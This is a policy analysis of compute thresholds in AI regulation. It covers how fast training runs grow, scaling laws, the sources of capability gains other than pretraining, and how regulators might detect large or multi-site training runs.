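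The conservative scenario in Epoch AI's study of model counts is the closest thing to a published forecast of a halt. In it, AI progress disappoints investors, and developers finish only the clusters already under construction. The cost of the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Even so, 61 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Runs don't stop growing completely, because the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year.

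Epoch AI also tested which assumptions most affected its count of models above 10^26. The assumed number of models close in size to the largest run had a large effect at first but little by 2030, because most models above the threshold would by then be far smaller than the leaders'. This supports the conclusion that a low fixed threshold eventually covers mainly models well below the largest, whether or not the largest runs keep growing.

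### How often would regulators have to change the number?

To keep a threshold at the same fraction of the largest runs, regulators have to raise it as fast as those runs grow. It has to double every six months if runs grow fourfold a year, every nine months if they grow 2.5-fold a year (the rate at which chip sales are growing), and about every 21 months if they grow 1.5-fold a year (the rate from GPT-4 to a Claude model of 10^26 FLOP).

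In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues (2025) proposed a schedule for updating the threshold while training compute grows quickly. They wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator only has enough staff to examine a limited number. They recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, and calculated that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for a doubling of training compute. They also suggested publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and developers would need some warning.

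If the largest training runs stopped growing, a regulator that still aimed to cover only 10 to 20 models would have to keep revising the threshold. In the illustration, the small developers pass 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 years, 2 × 10^27 after 4.7 years and 10^28 after 5.9 years. To exclude them, the regulator would have to keep raising the threshold for about three years after the leaders' runs stopped growing. Once every group had reached the limit, any threshold would cover either all of their largest models or none.

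The count matters less for other aims. Erben and colleagues asked whether a threshold should give regulators an early look at new kinds of model or cover every model with a certain level of ability. If the aim is an early look, the first few models above a given size are the most informative, so the threshold should rise as soon as regulators have studied them. If runs stopped growing, regulators would have no larger models to study. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of ability, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, even if nobody's runs grew. A regulator with this aim has no reason to exclude followers whose models are as dangerous as the leaders'.

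#### Letting the threshold adjust itself

A relative threshold would avoid repeated decisions about where to set it. Kumar and Manning describe one in which a regulator identifies the largest model at the start of each three-month period, and the duties apply to any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. If Grok 4 were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's and half the American one. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover about 15 models a year, the number that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover.

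Erben and colleagues objected that developers would find it hard to plan around a moving threshold, and that leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose. One very large run can also exempt every other developer from the duties. If Anthropic's next model took 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov guesses, the threshold would triple to 1.5 × 10^26. A new model of 10^26 would then fall outside the rules, although models of that size would be no less capable than before.

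If the largest runs stopped growing, a relative threshold would stop moving, and these problems would largely disappear. But it would then have no advantage over a fixed threshold at the same level. A relative threshold is most useful while runs are growing at an unpredictable rate, because it follows the size of actual runs and can't overshoot them as a scheduled increase can.

### The EU's power to amend its threshold

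Ansari points out that the AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. If runs had kept growing fourfold a year, this would be a serious weakness, because the Commission would have to double the threshold by delegated act every six months to keep up. As of July 2026, it had not changed the threshold. The largest known run is now about 50 times the threshold, whereas GPT-4 was only twice the threshold.

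If growth is uneven or stops, the Commission's discretion is more useful than a formula based on the old trend. Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 in 2025, when they expected runs to keep growing four- to fivefold a year. The case for that figure is weaker now, because raising the threshold to it would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, if the EU's count is close to Anthropic's. The benefit would also be temporary, since at fourfold annual growth followers would reach a tenfold higher threshold only 1.7 years later.

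Keeping the threshold at 10^25 also has a drawback, because the Commission may have to supervise a large and unpredictable number of models. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. Under *Article 52*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk. Each additional model can therefore give the Commission a dispute to handle as well as a notification.

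The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which gives the Commission a clearer reason to change the number when the leading developers' training runs change in size than when other developers catch up. If dozens of developers trained models at the limit, all of them would be state of the art in size, and the article doesn't mention a staff shortage as a reason to exclude some. The Commission could respond by hiring more evaluators or, as Kumar and Manning suggest, by making the duties lighter for less risky models.

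The Commission can risk setting the threshold somewhat too high, because it can still add a capable model below the threshold to the class by individual decision. But it would have to find that model first, while the provider of a model above the threshold has to report it. Slower growth would help the American states more than the EU, because only legislatures can change the states' thresholds, and those thresholds would take longer to fall far behind the largest runs.

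## Does the size of a training run still indicate what a model can do?

A very large training run usually produces a capable model, but a model from a smaller run is no longer necessarily weaker. Developers can also improve a model through better algorithms and data, reinforcement learning, more computation each time someone uses it, and training on the output of a larger model. If training runs stopped growing, developers would have a reason to rely more on all of these methods, and regulators could infer less about what a model can do from the size of its training run.

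### From compute to loss to capability

The case for compute thresholds depends on two relationships. More training compute lowers the pretraining loss, and models with a lower loss can usually do more.

Researchers have measured the first relationship well. A scaling law divides the loss into a part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and a part that shrinks as compute grows:

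loss = irreducible loss + constant ÷ compute^exponent

The exponent varies with the data and with how the developer splits text into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from experiments with small models, compared with 0.154 in the Chinchilla study. With those exponents, ten times as much compute removes 19% to 30% of the reducible part of the loss. If the law held at much larger sizes, going from 10^26 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP would remove 39% to 56% of it.

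The second relationship is looser, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and doesn't translate directly into an ability to write software or plan an attack. The relationship is clearest when a developer changes little except the size of the model. Meta trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of data, so the largest took ten times as much compute as the smallest. The three models score 94, 103 and 114 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

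Models from different developers differ in much more than size, and their scores follow compute less closely. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, scores 139. OpenAI's o1, which came out two months earlier, scores 142.

### Better algorithms and data

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the compute, the effective compute of a run that uses it is three times its FLOP count.

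Suppose efficiency triples every year, the rate Epoch AI used to calculate the best length for a training run. A developer that never trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute after one year, measured against today's algorithms, and 9 × 10^26 after two. It would match a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms when efficiency had improved 200-fold:

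years = ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8

It is hard to say how much more a model could do with 200 times the effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a rough guess that each tenfold increase improves a model's performance by about one standard deviation on the human scale, the distance from an average test-taker to one who beats 84% of the others. The guess is based largely on a comparison of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's exam results and has large error bars. On that basis, a 200-fold increase would add about 2.3 standard deviations.

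The speed of progress is also uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on hundreds of past models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only 3,360-fold over the same period. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of yearly recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years.

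| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years for a 10^26 run to match 2 × 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling every year (Epoch AI) | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.83 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Patel and Han | 1.88 | 8.4 |

All of these rates come from a period in which training runs were growing. They might not continue if runs stopped.

#### Do the gains depend on scale?

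Effective compute treats each improvement as a fixed multiplier that is the same for small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern features from a small language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most features each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of neural network, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

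They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They estimated by extrapolation that switching to transformers had improved efficiency 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. The other large gain, 3.7-fold, came from adopting the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, a change that also matters more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could account for.

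Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from older methods that helped more as training runs grew, rather than from new ones. That part of the progress would stop if runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited energy, chip shortages or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers might also overlook methods that help only in runs larger than they can carry out.

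Scale also makes effective compute awkward to define. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two. An effective compute figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which algorithm it is measured against.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of scale dependence as a formula:

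capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If training compute were fixed, better algorithms would raise capability only until their quality caught up with the compute. A run held at 10^26 FLOP might therefore never match one of 2 × 10^28. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If so, researchers who expected runs to stay the same size would look for different methods.

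There are other reasons to doubt that progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little sign of scale dependence in its data. An invention can also help a run of fixed size, even if it would help a larger one more. A developer whose budget never changed would still have gained a lot by switching from LSTMs to transformers.

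Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, and run sizes change little in that time. If so, the companies could have had most of the gains they measure without larger runs. Consistent with this, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with several models that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

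A halt in the growth of training runs would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it. How much it slowed would depend on the cause of the halt. If communication delays limited the size of single runs, developers could use their spare chips for experiments to find better methods. A shortage of chips or power would restrict those experiments too.

#### Who gains from efficiency?

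*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer can do more with its existing budget (the performance effect). The largest investors can use the performance effect to reach new abilities first and stay ahead while older abilities spread.

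If a leader's training runs stay at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a follower's stay at 10^25, and efficiency triples every year for both, the follower matches the leader's original model after 3.1 years. By then the leader has 9 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, still 30 times the follower's. If efficiency gains are larger at larger scales, the gap widens.

If the follower's runs kept growing, a latency limit would let them catch up with the leader's in size, and the leader would lose this advantage. Until then, the two effects create separate problems for a regulator. The most advanced abilities appear first in the leaders' models, which are easy to find because they are few and expensive. The same abilities later appear in smaller runs, which a fixed threshold may miss.

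### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, so it does not capture any improvement from that later stage. In December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic published figures that illustrate how large this improvement can be. They combine the pretraining losses OpenAI had disclosed for its models with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) both report the figures.

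| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

Anthropic built its index by adding private tests to Epoch AI's method, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but here they agree closely.

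GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. OpenAI must have gained those points after pretraining, since the pretrained models were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and beat GPT-4o by ten points, so better pretraining still helped, though less than the later training that produced o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

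None of these figures measures compute. A model's loss depends on its data and algorithms as well as on the size of the run, and OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for o1's reinforcement learning, so the figures don't prove that o1 took no more training compute than GPT-4o. A count that included reinforcement learning, as California's does, would have put o1 higher than a count of pretraining alone. Some of o1's lead also came from extra computation at the time of use, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering.

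Kaplan concludes that a model's loss puts a lower limit on its abilities but no upper limit. Much the same is true of training compute, if the developer is competent.

The change in methods also appears in the overall trend. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A comment on the forum page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Improvement in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers. Under either explanation, larger pretraining runs did not cause the acceleration.

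#### Has pretraining stopped mattering?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This might suggest that nearly all of the company's progress over those years, up to 2025, came from the stages after pretraining.

Since then, pretraining has improved quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase and says the set is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but he doubts it. Even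 if the acceleration is real, the curve doesn't show how much of it came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms or data.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives a reason to expect pretraining to remain important. He thinks the later methods mostly harness intelligence that a model acquires by learning to predict data. If he is right, reinforcement learning would eventually stop improving a given pretrained model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are unsure how much further progress depends on better pretraining. They find it plausible that later training alone would be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable models.

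#### Would a limit on run size favour it?

Kaplan objects to proposals to cap pretraining loss because a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models behaving in ways people didn't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks and scoring rules) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

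A physical limit would create a similar incentive if it restricted pretraining more than reinforcement learning, as communication delays probably would. In reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can generate thousands of attempts at once and exchange little data until the next parameter update. Long attempts would still take a while, because the model generates each one token by token. A shortage of chips or power wouldn't favour reinforcement learning this way, since both stages need the same hardware. A developer would then choose whichever stage improved the model more per FLOP.

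The American thresholds count compute used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so developers can't evade them by moving compute from the first to the second. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, although they knew that later improvements could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers could evade a threshold of that kind by moving compute to reinforcement learning.

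### More computation when the model is used

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more computation per answer. The model can reason through more steps, or it can make many attempts from which a person or another program picks the best. Software called scaffolding can run the model repeatedly and give it a memory and tools such as a web browser. Researchers call running a trained model "inference" and using more computation for it "inference scaling".

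Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a reasoning model pretrained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could match a conventional model pretrained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run. However, the reasoning model needs more computation each time someone uses it.

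That cost matters much more to some users than to others. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates:

short answer of 1,000 tokens ≈ 2 × 10^14 FLOP

long answer of 100,000 tokens ≈ 2 × 10^16 FLOP

Inference scaling can be too expensive for ordinary customers but still affordable for a small number of dangerous uses. A company that served five billion long answers would use 10^26 FLOP, as much as a training run at the American threshold. A company with that many customers might spend less by training a better model than by having a weaker one reason for longer. But someone who wanted a thousand long answers for a cyberattack would need only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a large developer's cluster performs in a second.

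Compute used for inference doesn't count towards a training compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly, but only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured. The hundredfold saving is ten times the estimate for reasoning models, and it probably wouldn't apply to every task. Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise a correct answer, as in mathematics or programming.

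A limit on the size of training runs would make inference scaling more attractive, because inference scaling doesn't require one large, tightly connected cluster, and separate attempts can run on separate machines. The main physical constraint is that a model generates each line of reasoning one token at a time, so a line with ten times as many tokens takes about ten times as long.

### Distillation from larger models

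In ordinary pretraining, a small model learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, a larger model can also supply the probability it gives to every other possible token, so the small model gets more information from the same text. The larger model can instead write worked solutions for the small model to imitate. The small model then needs less compute to reach a given level of performance than it would with ordinary text alone.

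Small models can now score as well as much larger ones from the recent past. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scores 140 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-5 nano, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its performance came from distillation rather than reinforcement learning or better data.

Distillation by itself mostly helps developers who are behind and makes models cheaper to run. Somebody has to train the large model first, and the small model usually doesn't surpass it at tasks learned by imitation. But a developer that has reached the limit on run size could combine distillation with inference scaling by training its next model on answers that its best model had reasoned out at length. It could repeat this without a larger run, as long as the quality of the answers didn't decline.

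A limit would therefore give the leaders a new use for distillation, while followers would have the same reasons to use it as before. The AI Act partly addresses this. Heim and Koessler quote a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, that counts synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative training compute. The passage doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher, so regulators could still leave that out.

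### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and fast-changing, and thought people overestimated their ability to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She noted that no model then in use met the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so it was based on a belief about future models rather than on evidence of harm from existing ones. According to Ansari, she also objected that thresholds ignored improvements at the inference stage.

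Heim and Koessler replied that this overlooked the role of thresholds as a first filter. They accepted that effective compute tracks risk better than training compute, but thought it much harder to measure. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, perhaps gradually, and advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as that happened.

Hooker has been more right about the facts than her critics. Heim and Koessler wrote in the year when progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed and OpenAI released o1. In hindsight, they look wrong both to have expected gradual change and to have advised leaving out reinforcement learning. By February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) was warning that nearly every major AI regulation assumed larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities, and that recent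 events had undermined this assumption.

The threshold of 10^26 operations has since ranked some models incorrectly by capability. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, but several Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, and were therefore more capable, did not cross it.

Hooker's broader conclusion, that thresholds will fail to reduce risk, is harder to judge because the laws are new and their effect depends on what regulators do with the models they examine. Ansari shares many of her objections but still considers thresholds useful for a first selection of models.

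A first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no examination. Such misses have become more likely since 2024 because all four alternatives to larger runs produce capable models with less training compute. The case for using compute as a first filter is therefore weak at a threshold of 10^26 and stronger at the EU's 10^25, which leaves more room for error. Even 10^25 is close to the training compute of some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V4, whose pretraining used slightly less.

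Regulators could keep the filter working by lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, but this would gradually remove one of its main advantages, which is that the high cost of large training runs was supposed to keep universities and small companies outside the rules. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years to cover the same level of ability. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, and with chips improving at the recent rate, a run of that size would by then cost about $1 million, which many universities and small companies could afford.

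## Can regulators use the engineering limits to detect or restrict large runs?

Regulators can find most data centres large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, because these sites need tens of thousands of AI chips and the power and cooling to run them. Finding out whether the chips are training a single model is harder and usually requires records from the owner or a cloud company. Restricting large runs through the hardware is harder still. The United States included the speed of connections between chips in its export controls in 2022 but dropped that criterion a year later, and no chip on the market enforces a limit on the size of a training run.

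### The traces of a large run

The hardware formula gives the number of chips a developer needs. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, with chips as fast as an H100:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

A run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) would take about 145,000 chips, and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would take 5.8 million. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them on one site or link a few sites with dedicated fibre.

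Chip sales records can help regulators detect large runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further research. A million H100s in one place could do 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so sales records alone can't rule out a large secret run.

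New chips are easier to track than those already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A few factories make nearly all new chips, whereas smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

Developers also have to arrange power years in advance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found that American grid operators took more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 megawatts (MW) or more. Utilities therefore often learn of a large site long before training starts. A developer that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for the grid, but it needs turbines and a gas supply, which are also easy to notice.

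Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that it could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

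Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but they acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A site with 10,000 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is above the EU's threshold but only about a third of the one set by American states, so satellites are better suited to monitoring the American threshold. A fixed threshold becomes harder to monitor from outside as chips improve, because a training run of the same size needs less power. The 29,000 H100s in the example above draw about 40 MW, but the chips planned for Meta's Hyperion site would provide the same capacity with about 11 MW.

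The largest runs will stay conspicuous if they keep growing. Epoch AI has forecast that they will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) by 2030.

#### Telling training from other work

The size of a site shows how large a training run it could support, but its chips can also serve users or run experiments. Colossus 2 can perform 10^26 operations in about two days, too short a time for an outside observer to notice anything unusual.

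Cloud companies have better information because they bill customers for chip time, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Ansari thinks monitoring through such records is possible today, since providers already log the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic. He describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold.

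Software can also recognise training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method on training disguised as other work. Nobody has published how often a method based on power use alone mistakes other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

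Cloud records don't cover companies that train models on their own hardware, which leaves a large gap. To close it, regulators need a reporting duty that applies to cluster owners.

### The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110

The United States imposed such a duty for a little over a year. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. The rule applied to machines in a single data centre that had a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

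At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the order's threshold peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s reaches its training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The government would therefore have known which sites could complete a reportable run in about a month, whether or not a developer had started one.

The network condition was there because computing speed alone doesn't make a cluster suitable for training. A data centre can hold 100,000 chips that work in small groups, each answering different users' questions. If the links between the groups are slow, the chips would spend most of a large training run waiting for data from one another. A network speed of 100 Gbit/s is 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s), about a quarter of what InfiniBand provides for each H100 in a typical training cluster. A fast network isn't enough either, since many smaller data centres have one. Together, the two conditions picked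 out clusters that could train one very large model.

Both numbers would have needed regular updates. Colossus 2 has about 15 times the speed in the rule. The order also didn't specify a number format, so 100,000 H100s would have met the speed condition with 16-bit arithmetic and 50,000 with 8-bit.

Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested whether the reports were accurate. The state laws that followed apply to developers of frontier models, so a company that only owns a cluster doesn't have to report it under them.

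### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power at one site can split a run across several. With ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients after every step. This requires very fast links, which large companies can afford to build.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4. The links between buildings have only about a third to an eighth of the bandwidth available inside each building, so Meta uses them for data-parallel traffic and keeps more demanding exchanges local. Only 11.3% of total traffic crosses between buildings. Meta now wants to train on millions of chips, which would mean connecting regions more than 200 kilometres apart.

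Other companies have linked sites that are farther apart. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and reached 49% utilisation, compared with 51% at a single site. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager said the network of sites would support a single job, but the company gave no measurements comparable to Nvidia's.

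#### A 10 GW run on paper

In Epoch AI's scenario for a much larger multi-site run, a developer builds data centres beside 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and links them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The data centres have 10 GW of power in total and could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. The run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Each exchange of gradients takes about 220 milliseconds, including the 24 milliseconds a signal takes to travel the length of the network. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would take only about 5% longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building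 the data centres.

The weak point is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from the square-root rule of Bergsma and colleagues. It is more than ten times the size of the largest batches in the experiments with Muon and SOAP. With batches of 100 million tokens, the run would need 20 million steps of 0.43 seconds each. A 0.22-second exchange at each step would then lengthen training by as much as 51%, unless the developer built faster links or overlapped the exchange with other work.

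Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to spread their clusters over several sites mainly at scales above 10 GW. More sites mean more permits, more possible points of failure and more complicated software.

#### Synchronising less often

A second group of methods works with much slower links. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters since the last exchange and use the result to update a shared copy, from which every site continues. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much data.

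The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo could run for as many as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same performance.

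Google has since made the method more flexible. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split the model into 24 fragments and exchange one at every step, so each is exchanged once every 24 steps. A central program collects the updates in the background. If one group of chips is slow or fails, the others keep training and the program leaves that group out until it returns.

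Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. The links between regions ran at only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which the company says existing connections between data centres can roughly provide. Training went about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The researchers call the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would install faster links first.

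In smaller tests, the method produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched ordinarily trained ones. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so these tests don't show how well the method would work at the frontier.

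Developers may split training across separate groups of chips for reasons unrelated to power. In a large cluster, chips fail so often that ordinary training keeps stopping. Douillard and colleagues simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption. Chips training as a single group spent 40% of their time on useful work, compared with 80% when they were split into eight groups.

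#### Training over the internet

Small companies have used related methods to train models on computers in different places, connected over the internet. When Epoch AI reviewed this work in December 2025, the largest such pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. The largest active network did 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s of useful work. At that speed, it would take three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

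Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years if that growth continued and frontier runs grew fivefold a year. It did not expect them to catch up before 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. They would catch up sooner if frontier runs stopped growing.

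Multi-site training generally weakens oversight that depends on the size of individual sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reports the worry that governments would find it harder to know who has enough computing power to train a frontier model. This is less of a problem for large companies, because even the smallest site in the 10 GW scenario would have about six times the threshold speed in the 2023 cluster rule, and the run would need as many chips and as much power as it would on a single campus. A reporting rule that counted all of an owner's linked data centres together would give a better picture than one that counted each separately.

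### Export controls on bandwidth and memory

The United States has also tried to affect who can do large runs by restricting chip exports. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, restricted sales to China of chips that both exceeded a certain processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions.

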